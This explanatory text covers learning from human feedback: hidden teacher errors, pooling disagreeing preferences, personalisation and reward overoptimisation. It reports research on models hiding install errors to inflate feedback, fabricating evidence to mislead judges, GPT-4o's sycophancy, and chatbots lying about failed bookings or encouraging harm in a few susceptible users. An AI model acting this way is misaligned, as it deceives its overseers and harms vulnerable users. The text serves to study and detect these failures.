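There is some evidence that a better general model is possible. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) proposes a model that allows for consistent mistakes and adapts to a particular person over a short period. This model predicted people's behaviour better than the noisily rational model did. According to the paper, it should also improve reward learning, but that is left for later work.

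### When the teacher can't see everything

A teacher can be alert and unbiased and still give misleading feedback because they didn't see what the agent did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a package that depends on them. The person sees only a log, and the agent can run the installation with a setting that keeps error messages out of the log.

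Suppose the person sees a log that mentions only the drivers, and thinks it equally likely that the agent never tried to install CUDA (worth 1 to them) and that it failed and hid the error (worth −5). On average, that log is worth −2 to them.

| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Value to someone who sees only the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Drivers and CUDA | 11 | 11 |
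| Agent didn't try | Drivers only | 1 | −2 |
| Failed and reported the error | Drivers and an error | −4 | −4 |
| Failed and hid the error | Drivers only | −5 | −2 |

With β = 1, the person prefers the hidden failure to the reported one 88% of the time. If they had seen everything, they would have preferred the reported one 73% of the time.

Now suppose the installation works half the time. An agent that reports errors is worth 3.5 on average and appears to be worth the same. An agent that hides them is worth 3 but appears to be worth 4.5, so standard training produces the agent that hides errors. Training would favor reporting errors only if the person were more than 83% sure that a short log meant a hidden failure. In general, training favors hiding errors when the person's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), where r is how much worse they consider a hidden failure than a reported one (1 in this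 example).

Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. The agent looks better because it makes people overestimate its work more than the best policy would. Suspicion can cause a second failure, overjustification, in which the agent corrects people's low opinion of its work but does the work less well. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, a successful installation normally produces no message. If the person assumes that silence means the agent did nothing, the agent learns to produce a long log that the person doesn't want to read. Similarly, a PhD student might spend a whole meeting proving that they worked hard last week, leaving no time to plan the next week.

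Lang and colleagues prove that if standard training chooses a policy that isn't truly the best, and rejects the ones that are, its choice must show at least one of these failures. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the person. It also covers DPO. (Sycophancy exploits a similar gap between what pleases the teacher and what is good.)

### Modelling what the teacher believes

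If the agent knew what the person believed on seeing each log, it could treat their feedback as a judgment of those beliefs instead of what really happened. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated cases. Standard training never found the best policy, while training that allowed for the person's beliefs found it in three cases. The researchers attribute one of those three successes to luck.

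The CUDA example above was the case that still failed, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent switched off error messages. The person's feedback therefore can't show how they would value each version separately, even with unlimited data and a perfect model of their beliefs. Without this ambiguity, small errors in the model of their beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

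Nobody forms a precise belief about everything that happened inside a computer, however. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest modelling beliefs about a few features that people care about. Their formula for a person's feedback on an observation o is

feedback(o) = sum over features of (how strongly the person believes the feature is present in o) × (how much they like it)

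In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand trying to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people thought it had succeeded and gave positive feedback. An agent that knew about this mistake could infer that people liked grasping, not hovering in front of the ball. Similarly, if a teacher praises a summary without noticing a false figure, the assistant should learn that the teacher values accuracy, not that they like the false figure.

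The agent's list of features can differ from the person's, as long as it can express every combination of beliefs and wants that the person's list can. Lang and Forré call this "covering" and propose building such a list from the internal features of large AI models. The proposal is theoretical, and the hard part in practice would be finding out what people believed when they gave their feedback.

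### Changing the model, the teacher or the view

A designer can try to get teachers to give feedback the way the agent's model assumes, rather than changing the model to fit them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did this by training people, rewording the questions, and showing people the calculated partial return or regret of each clip. Showing those figures brought people's choices close to the intended model. But calculating them requires the true reward function, so this was a test of the idea rather than a practical method.

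Training teachers has an advantage even if researchers find a perfect description of how people choose, because an algorithm may learn more easily from a simpler way of choosing. Training is meant to change how people express their wants without changing the wants themselves, but the two can be hard to separate. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement because they knew their answers would train an AI system. Training may also make judging more tiring, so it may not help teachers who are already tired. And it can't help teachers judge errors that the agent has hidden from them.

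To catch hidden errors, people need a better view of what happened. Lang and colleagues suggest combining judgements based on partial information with a smaller number of fully informed ones, which cost more to collect. They also suggest letting people question the agent about anything they couldn't see. But its answers may be unreliable, because its training may have rewarded it for hiding errors.

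The UK AI Security Institute favours strengthening human judgement more broadly. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, identify five bottlenecks in human supervision:

- biased judgement that depends on context
- differing and disputed values
- limited attention and capacity
- limited ability to imagine what would have happened otherwise
- too little expertise to check the work

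The tired teacher suffers from the first and third, and someone who can't tell whether a program works suffers from the last. Voudouris and colleagues call for research that draws on the cognitive and social sciences to keep human judgements reliable as AI systems produce more work than people can check, including work beyond their expertise.

An AI assistant could point out errors before the teacher judges, much as Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018. But assistants make mistakes too. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiments, a strong model often failed to recognise correct repairs. A teacher who relied on such an assistant could become more confident without becoming more accurate.

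In the CUDA example, an easier solution would be for the designer to record errors in a log that the agent can't change, and show them to the person before asking which attempt was better.

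## Learning from people who disagree

Two teachers can read the same summaries and want different things, and a clearer view of the agent's work doesn't resolve that. Developers usually pool comparisons from many people and fit one reward model to all of them. The model receives the request and the two answers, but not who chose between them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context. The model still has to give each answer a single score.

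### Pooled comparisons work like a vote

Suppose 100 people compare the three summaries without making mistakes. Sixty are accuracy-first and give accuracy a weight of 3 and brevity a weight of 1, so they rank the summaries A, B, C. The other 40 are brevity-first and swap the weights, so they rank them B, C, A.

The Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by how many others it beats. Here a person's first choice gets two points, their second gets one and their last gets none.

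| Summary | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| C | 0 | 40 | 40 |

B wins, even though 60 people prefer A to everything else. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks outputs in the same order as the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair is equally likely to come up.

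When the loss is as low as possible, the model predicts the same total number of wins for each output as that output actually got. An output with a higher reward always has more predicted wins, so the order of the rewards must match the order of the actual wins. In this example, no set of three scores could fit all three comparisons. The best fit puts B 0.31 above A and C 1.24 below A, so it predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

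Without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40, so including C, which is nobody's favourite, changes which of the other two summaries gets the higher reward. People can also gain by lying. If 21 of the accuracy-first people pretended to prefer C to B, B would fall to 119 points and A would win.

B is arguably the right choice, since its average value to the 100 people is 2.9, compared with 2.2 for A. The Borda count does worse when a minority cares far more than the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which helps most users slightly and hurts poorer students badly. Averaging people's ratings would account for how strong their preferences are, but would also give more power to people with extreme views.

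### Carelessness, information and values

What a developer should do about a disagreement depends on its cause.

| Cause | Sign in the data | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The same person answers the same question differently | Repeat some questions and give unreliable answers less weight |
| Different information | Disagreement shrinks when everyone has the same documents and instructions | Supply what was missing |
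| Different values | People are consistent, and the same people side together on related questions | Keep the disagreement and decide how to handle it |

People often give careless feedback. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They were more consistent when they had first called an answer "much better" (74%) than "slightly better" (59%). If people made a mistake in one comparison out of five, they would agree with themselves 68% of the time. At that error rate, two people with identical tastes would disagree on 32% of comparisons, so this much disagreement is not evidence that teachers have different values.

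Removing a few bad annotators wouldn't solve this, because typical annotators' scores also vary. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings that 1,500 people from 75 countries gave to answers from 21 language models. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared pairs of ratings that the same person gave to answers to similar requests. For the median person in PRISM, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in more than half of the pairs. Some of these gaps may be reasonable, because the requests weren't identical.

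When people disagree because one of them lacks information, it can look like carelessness or a difference in values. A teacher who has read the original document may reject a summary that looks fine to someone who hasn't. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) separates unclear instructions from items that don't contain enough information to judge, since better instructions won't fix the second problem. Vague requests can also cause disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators often disagreed because two answers were based on different but valid readings of the request. Other disagreements were about style or whether the model should have refused.

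Differences in values should remain after both checks. In PRISM, seven religious and seven irreligious people asked almost the same question, "Does God exist?" Kirk and colleagues found that people's preferences still differed in such cases. Differing values could explain this, but only repeated questions could rule out carelessness. A habit that all the teachers share, such as favouring long answers, won't show up as disagreement.

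### Learning a range of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each output a range of possible rewards instead of one number. In one version, the model learns a mean μ and a spread σ for each output. When a teacher picks a over b, the loss is

−log Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below t. In the summary example, the true values of A have a mean of 2.2 and a standard deviation of 0.98, compared with 2.9 and 0.49 for B. A is therefore the more divisive summary. More data wouldn't make this spread disappear, because it comes from real differences between people. Another version of the method learns a probability for each of several fixed reward levels.

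The researchers tested both versions on HH-RLHF, a collection of comparisons from Anthropic. In half of the comparisons, people picked the more helpful answer, and in the other half, the less harmful one. The reward models weren't given the instruction that applied to each comparison. The researchers then gave the models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are requests worded to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

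| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed levels, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

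The cautious versions score an answer by the bottom 1% of its range, so it gets a low score if either group of teachers would strongly object to it. All of the improvement came from this caution, since learning a range without it made the models slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks.

The method also detected that the data mixed two standards. In the mean-and-spread version, differences between the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

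This experiment tested reward models, not chatbots trained on them. The two groups were also given different instructions, which divides them more cleanly than a real clash of values would. A wide range could just as easily come from careless answers, and under a cautious approach, whichever group dislikes an answer most can almost veto it.

### How far pooled training can fall short

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always work out which output has the highest average value from pooled comparisons alone. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much this can cost. They define a method's distortion as

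best achievable average value / average value after training

for the population where the method does worst. A distortion of 2 means that people could end up with half the value they might have had. They assume that each option is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and that everyone is noisily rational with the same β.

Suppose there are many options, and 20% of people value one of them, X, at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 80% value X at 0 and every other option at 0.1. With β = 5, the minority almost always picks X, while the majority picks it 38% of the time because they care little about the difference. Overall, X wins half of its comparisons. The other options also win half of their comparisons with one another, so X doesn't stand out in the pooled data. But X has an average value of 0.2 and the others have 0.08, so a method that misses X gives people only 40% of the average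 value it could.

When each person gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is 1.08 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10. The worst case gets worse as teachers become more reliable, because their choices reveal less about how strongly they feel.

When β is large, the standard procedure's distortion can be about twice this limit, even if the policy can move any distance from the starting model. If the policy has to stay close, the distortion of both the standard procedure and DPO can grow exponentially with β. This happens because the reward model fits common comparisons at the expense of rare ones, and the policy may then be restricted to answers that people rarely compared.

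An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lower limit. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat on average, which is the voting rule known as maximal lotteries. Although its worst case is better, it can still give a worse result in some cases. For the 100 people above, it would choose A, which beats both other summaries by 60 to 40 but has a lower average value than B.

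### Who supplies the feedback

A training method can only combine the preferences of the people who gave feedback. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 169,352 comparisons in HH-RLHF came from just 115 people, and that the dataset doesn't show who made which choice.

Kirk and colleagues found that people's region affected which models they preferred. One model ranked seven places lower among people in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher in Africa. The researchers also simulated letting a small panel choose one model for everybody. Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that people liked less. In the US data, compared with representative panels, panels of 100 white people chose models that suited the whole population better but non-white people worse. No model satisfied a majority. Even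 the most popular one was people's first choice at most 45% of the time when they saw it next to three others. PRISM includes only English speakers and leans towards white, Western participants.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers that expressed different values, such as traditional and secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country, so giving each country its own model would still leave plenty of disagreement. Together, the English answers of 21 language models matched only 41% of people's preferences.

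So recruiting a wider range of people to give feedback isn't enough if the answers they compare are all alike. When the researchers sampled four answers in the usual way, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time. Asking a model to write four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. Fine-tuning on these answers also made it much easier for models to learn a chosen set of values, though an AI judge, not people, picked the preferred answers in that test. The researchers then used this approach to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the five countries, with at least ten people judging answers to each of 2,582 requests.

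*PLURAL* (2026) uses a cheaper method, turning answers to a values survey into about 500,000 synthetic preference examples for 20 countries. In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the resulting models' answers more representative of their national values. The examples still depend on a guess about how a survey answer translates into a preference between two chatbot replies.

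### Ways to handle the disagreement

The table applies the main options to the 100 people above.

| Method | Summary people get | Average value | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote for a favourite | A | 2.2 | Ignores the other 40 people |
| Standard reward model (Borda) | B | 2.9 | A third option can change the winner |
| Average of everyone's ratings | B | 2.9 | People have to use the scale in the same way |
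| Nash learning (maximal lotteries) | A | 2.2 | Ignores how strongly people feel |
| A separate model for each group | A for 60 people, B for 40 | 3.2 | Less data for each model |
| A setting that users control | Whichever they choose | Up to 3.2 | Users have to know what they want |

A developer can choose a voting rule for its properties. For example, if one option beats every other head to head, maximal lotteries always picks it, while the Borda count may pick a different one. But whether a narrow majority should outweigh a minority with stronger feelings is a moral question, and choosing a rule only makes the developer's answer explicit.

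Separate models give the best result in this example, but real users belong to many groups. Ten yes-or-no traits, such as being over 45 or living in a city, produce up to 1,024 combinations, most with very little data. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) avoid this problem by training one policy that takes a user's groups into account. They prove that, with enough data, the policy meets the limit of Gölz and colleagues for every group at once. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The developer still has to name the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to.

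### Personalisation and its risks

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that pooled training serves an "average user" who doesn't exist. It proposes learning each person's preferences within safety limits that apply to everyone. The finding that no model was the first choice of a majority supports the criticism of pooled training, but it doesn't show that personalisation would do better.

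In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this by inviting 530 of the PRISM participants back two years later. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. One had been fine-tuned with DPO on everyone's ratings, and another had also learned a short code for each user.

| Model | First choice after one reply | Rating compared with the original model (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
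| Fine-tuned, with a code for each user | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Fine-tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original model | 22.0% | – |
| Original model with a description of the user in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the benefit came from the pooled ratings. Learning about the individual added only about 1.5 points, possibly because PRISM has a median of just 19 comparisons per person. The descriptions in prompts probably did badly because they led to shorter replies, which people tended to like less.

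The main objection to personalisation is that a model that learns what a user likes may also learn to agree with their mistakes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on requests containing claims that called for some pushback. Adding a matching profile of the user raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, while somebody else's profile made little difference. The effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The users were synthetic, so these figures don't show how often the problem occurs in practice.

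*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect, using two weeks of real conversations from 38 students. Profiles based on those conversations made Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini more likely to side with users who asked for personal advice. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change, so the problem isn't inevitable.

Pooled training can encourage flattery too. In PRISM-X, the two fine-tuned models, taken together, scored about half a point higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale than the two without that training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people's comparisons favour agreement only weakly, and often when the user is right. The preference varied between datasets. When a user made an invalid moral claim, people on the public site Chatbot Arena tended to prefer the more agreeable answer, while those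 in Zhang and colleagues' dataset slightly preferred the less agreeable one.

Personalisation can also damage other abilities. In *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025), reward models trained separately for each person predicted that person's preferences better on two of three datasets but became substantially worse at judging safety and reasoning. Personalisation may matter less for some social effects. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Changes in how close they felt to it came more from repeated use than from personalisation, though personalisation affected how they sought advice and shared information.

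These risks are a reason to limit what a user's preferences can change. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) suggests combining each person's reward model with a shared safety model that blocks unsafe answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving out the user's profile when a task calls for factual correction. The summary assistant could let each teacher set the length while applying the same standard of accuracy to everyone. Users may also prefer to give their preferences directly. In PRISM-X, participants gave personalisation based on their stated preferences and ratings an average acceptability score of 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or demographics.

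## Testing what the agent has learned

After training, the developer has to find out whether the policy does what its teachers want. The most convenient check is to measure how well the reward model predicts held-out feedback, which was not used to train it. A reward model can pass this check and still lead to a bad policy. Held-out comparisons mostly cover outputs that the starting model often writes, but training moves the policy towards the outputs with the highest predicted reward. Some of those score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them.

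### Why an accurate reward model can train a bad policy

Suppose 1% of the starting model's summaries contain an invented figure. The teacher values those summaries at 0 and the rest at about 3. The reward model scores the rest correctly, but it gives the ones with invented figures a 5 because they look precise. Only 2% of random pairs contain exactly one such summary, so the reward model can still predict 98% of held-out choices correctly.

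The table shows what the best policy under this reward model would do. As before, τ sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

| Price τ | Summaries with an invented figure | Average predicted reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1% | 3.02 | 2.97 |
| 1 | 7% | 3.14 | 2.79 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 3.71 | 1.93 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 4.94 | 0.10 |

In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with a real language model. When it answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong belief, it was wrong 3.1% of the time. The researchers calculated that this would rise to 37.7% if training optimised the model for a judge that rewarded agreement with the user. They had told the judge to reward agreement, so the result shows how common a rare error can become, but not how often real judges reward agreement.

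Researchers disagree about how well a reward model's held-out accuracy predicts the quality of the policy trained with it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found only a weak positive correlation between the two. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) is more favourable, finding that accuracy on human preferences predicted people's opinion of the trained model better than the other measures it tested. It also found that a reward model's lower scores across different areas tended to be better predictors than its average score, which makes sense if a policy can exploit any weak area.

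*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 trained similarly good policies. But top-scoring reward models often didn't help when they came from a different base model than the policy. A low score is therefore a good reason to reject a reward model, but a high score doesn't show that the model is safe to optimise.

### Overoptimisation

When a policy is trained against a fixed reward model, the predicted reward almost always keeps rising, but the true quality of the policy's behaviour often rises for a while and then falls, which is called overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this fall using a large reward model in place of human teachers, because enough human judgements would have cost too much. The large model labelled the better answer in each pair, and the researchers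 trained smaller reward models on those labels.

They then optimised for the smaller models in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which means writing n answers and keeping the one with the highest predicted reward. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the change in true reward:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
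- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. This β isn't the rationality parameter. Roughly, α is how fast the policy improves at first, and β is how fast the reward model's errors offset that improvement.

Suppose the summary assistant has made-up values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β. The peak then comes at d = α/(2β) = 2. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n.

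| Summaries to choose from | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2 | 1 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Choosing from 22,000 summaries gives a worse result than choosing from ten. Random errors in the reward model can't easily explain this, because if well-behaved random errors were the only problem, some of the apparent improvement would be luck, but the true reward would never fall. Gao and colleagues think it falls mainly because the policy's answers become unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may always have been better in that data, so the policy learns to write answers far longer than anyone wants.

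The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from results up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. More comparisons and larger reward models led to better results and less overoptimisation. A larger policy didn't overoptimise more.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, so doing without a separate reward model doesn't avoid overoptimization.

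In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and found that the peak, the highest achievable gain, grew in line with √(log M). If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise it by only 41%. For their smallest reward model, a formula with log M fitted almost as well, but the square root fitted significantly better for the two larger models when the labels had no noise.

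Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and reweighted existing answers instead of training policies. All three studies also used an AI model's judgments in place of people's, so they leave out a second source of error, the mistakes people can make about what they are judging.

### Training that misleads human judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and a judge had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and a judge with programming experience had ten minutes to check it. Judges earned more for correct decisions.

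The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model for passing two simple tests, which imitated how people check code. Each row of the table compares a model before and after reinforcement learning. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both times.

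| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed, so approval rose mostly because the models became more convincing. The question-answering models got better at fabricating evidence and made more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the judges wrote. Judges spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

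These were small models working on hard tasks, and judges with more time might have done better. But many users spend less than three minutes on an answer before clicking thumbs up or thumbs down.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

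OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of the cause. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new reward probably made the sycophancy worse, because user feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that isolates the effect of this reward. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

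Several checks failed to stop the release:

- Automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Expert testers didn't name sycophancy as a problem, though some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some worried more about its tone and style.

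OpenAI chose the users' positive response over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial couldn't have shown whether the testers were right, because it measured whether users liked the answers, which was much the same thing that the new reward encouraged.

Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a release, even when the metrics were good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its automated tests and user trials, let some volunteers try models early, and announce even small updates and describe their known limitations. OpenAI's accounts don't show how well these measures worked.

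### Manipulation aimed at a few users

GPT-4o's flattery was so widespread that people noticed it within days. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a failure that would be harder to spot. They trained chatbots with repeated rounds of KTO, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and gave that answer higher ratings. In therapy-like conversations, some users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour, such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to give it.

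The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. In the main version of the experiment, the descriptions hinted that susceptible users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the chatbot also learned to target them without such hints.

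Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the change. Even when every user was susceptible, training often had no effect on the scores, and with 2% the scores matched those of the original model. Two attempted fixes also fell short:

- **Adding safety examples.** Even when these made up 75% of the training data, they didn't reduce the harmful behaviour by much, but they did improve the model's scores on the standard tests.
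- **Filtering out harmful conversations with an AI judge.** This often helped. But in the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about success and instead tried to talk users out of booking.

No real users took part, and the researchers accept that some of the simulated ones were unrealistic. The study shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in commercial chatbots. Developers should still be wary of average scores, because a chatbot that harms one user in 50 can have an excellent average.

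### A testing procedure

No single test would have caught all of these failures, so a developer needs several:

1. **Collect fresh feedback on the trained policy's own outputs.** This shows whether teachers like what the policy does now, which old comparisons can't. It misses errors that teachers can't see and ones the policy has learned to make convincing.
2. **Have experts check some outputs against the truth.** They need enough time and access to the original document, or a thorough set of tests for a program. Small samples miss rare failures. If 1% of summaries contain an invented figure, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. Expert checks also can't settle questions of taste.
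3. **Test the policy in settings unlike its training.** This can reveal whether it has learned the intended lesson or just the training examples. But it may miss behaviour that depends on a particular kind of user, so the developer should also rerun requests from training with the user's details changed.
4. **Measure sycophancy separately.** General quality tests can miss it or even reward it.
5. **Search for outputs that score highly for bad reasons.** This looks directly for the reward model's errors, but only finds the kinds that somebody can recognise.

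*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) reviews several ways to measure sycophancy. The simplest is to ask questions with known answers and see whether the model agrees with a user's mistake. For advice that has no single right answer, a framework called ELEPHANT compares the model's replies with human judgements on five behaviours, including emotional validation and moral endorsement.

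Noshin and colleagues also studied how users on a Reddit forum detect flattery. Some proposed deliberately bad business ideas, pretended to be somebody else, or asked the same question in different ways. A developer could easily turn these tricks into tests, for example by asking the assistant to review the same summary twice, once as the user's work and once as a stranger's.

Such tests can count welcome support as a fault, because some people dealing with trauma or isolation wanted affirming replies. A test should therefore distinguish kindness from agreement with a false claim. It should also report results separately for different groups of users, because an average could hide the targeting that Williams and colleagues found.

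A developer can search for bad reasons by sorting the policy's outputs by predicted reward and reading the top ones. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. A second reward model can also help. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), policies that put most weight on harmlessness refused to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The reward model used in training rewarded the refusal, but a held-out one penalised it. The two models may share other errors, though, and AI judges often overlook real fixes, so people should check a sample of cases where both models agree.

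Dandapanthula and colleagues propose a more systematic search called envelope sampling. It starts with the outputs that a policy would produce if it optimised for the current judge, then gives extra weight to the rarer ones. Without this weighting, the search would mostly find whichever kind of bad output the judge overrates most. In the trivia test, correcting the judge with 256 labels on the original model's answers left the error rate above 33%, while using the same number of labels on answers from envelope sampling reduced it to 2.1%.

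They also tried this on medical notes written from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded notes for recording vital signs, so it overrated notes that invented them. The researchers used eight labelled notes to rewrite the judge's instructions and then trained the model. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% when the eight came from the original model's usual output, but fell to 1.0% when they came from envelope sampling. Another AI model supplied the labels, so doctors might have judged the notes differently. The theory behind the method also assumes that the judge is already roughly right, which a developer usually can't verify.

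### How well the remedies work

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from its starting model, had much the same effect as stopping training early. The penalty made the true reward level off sooner, but at any given distance from the starting model, the policy was no better than one trained without it. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

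Either way, the developer has to decide how far to optimize the policy. Aouad and colleagues' theory suggests letting the KL divergence grow in line with log M, where M is the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence. A developer can also stop when fresh feedback gets worse, but this fails if the policy is learning to mislead its judges, because their approval may keep rising.

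**Ensembles of reward models** help when the models make different mistakes. Using the lowest of five scores removes the incentive to invent figures if only one model overrates them, but not if all five learned from teachers who never checked the figures. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews experiments in which cautious ways of combining the scores substantially reduced overoptimisation, especially with noisy labels. But Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that policies could still exploit errors shared by every model. Ensembles worked better when their members differed from the start of pretraining, rather than only in fine-tuning. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains that adding more models isn't enough because their average settles on whatever bias they share.

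**Repeated rounds of feedback** address the cause more directly, because teachers judge the new kinds of output that each round produces. If α and β stay the same in every round, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the true reward. Going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four.

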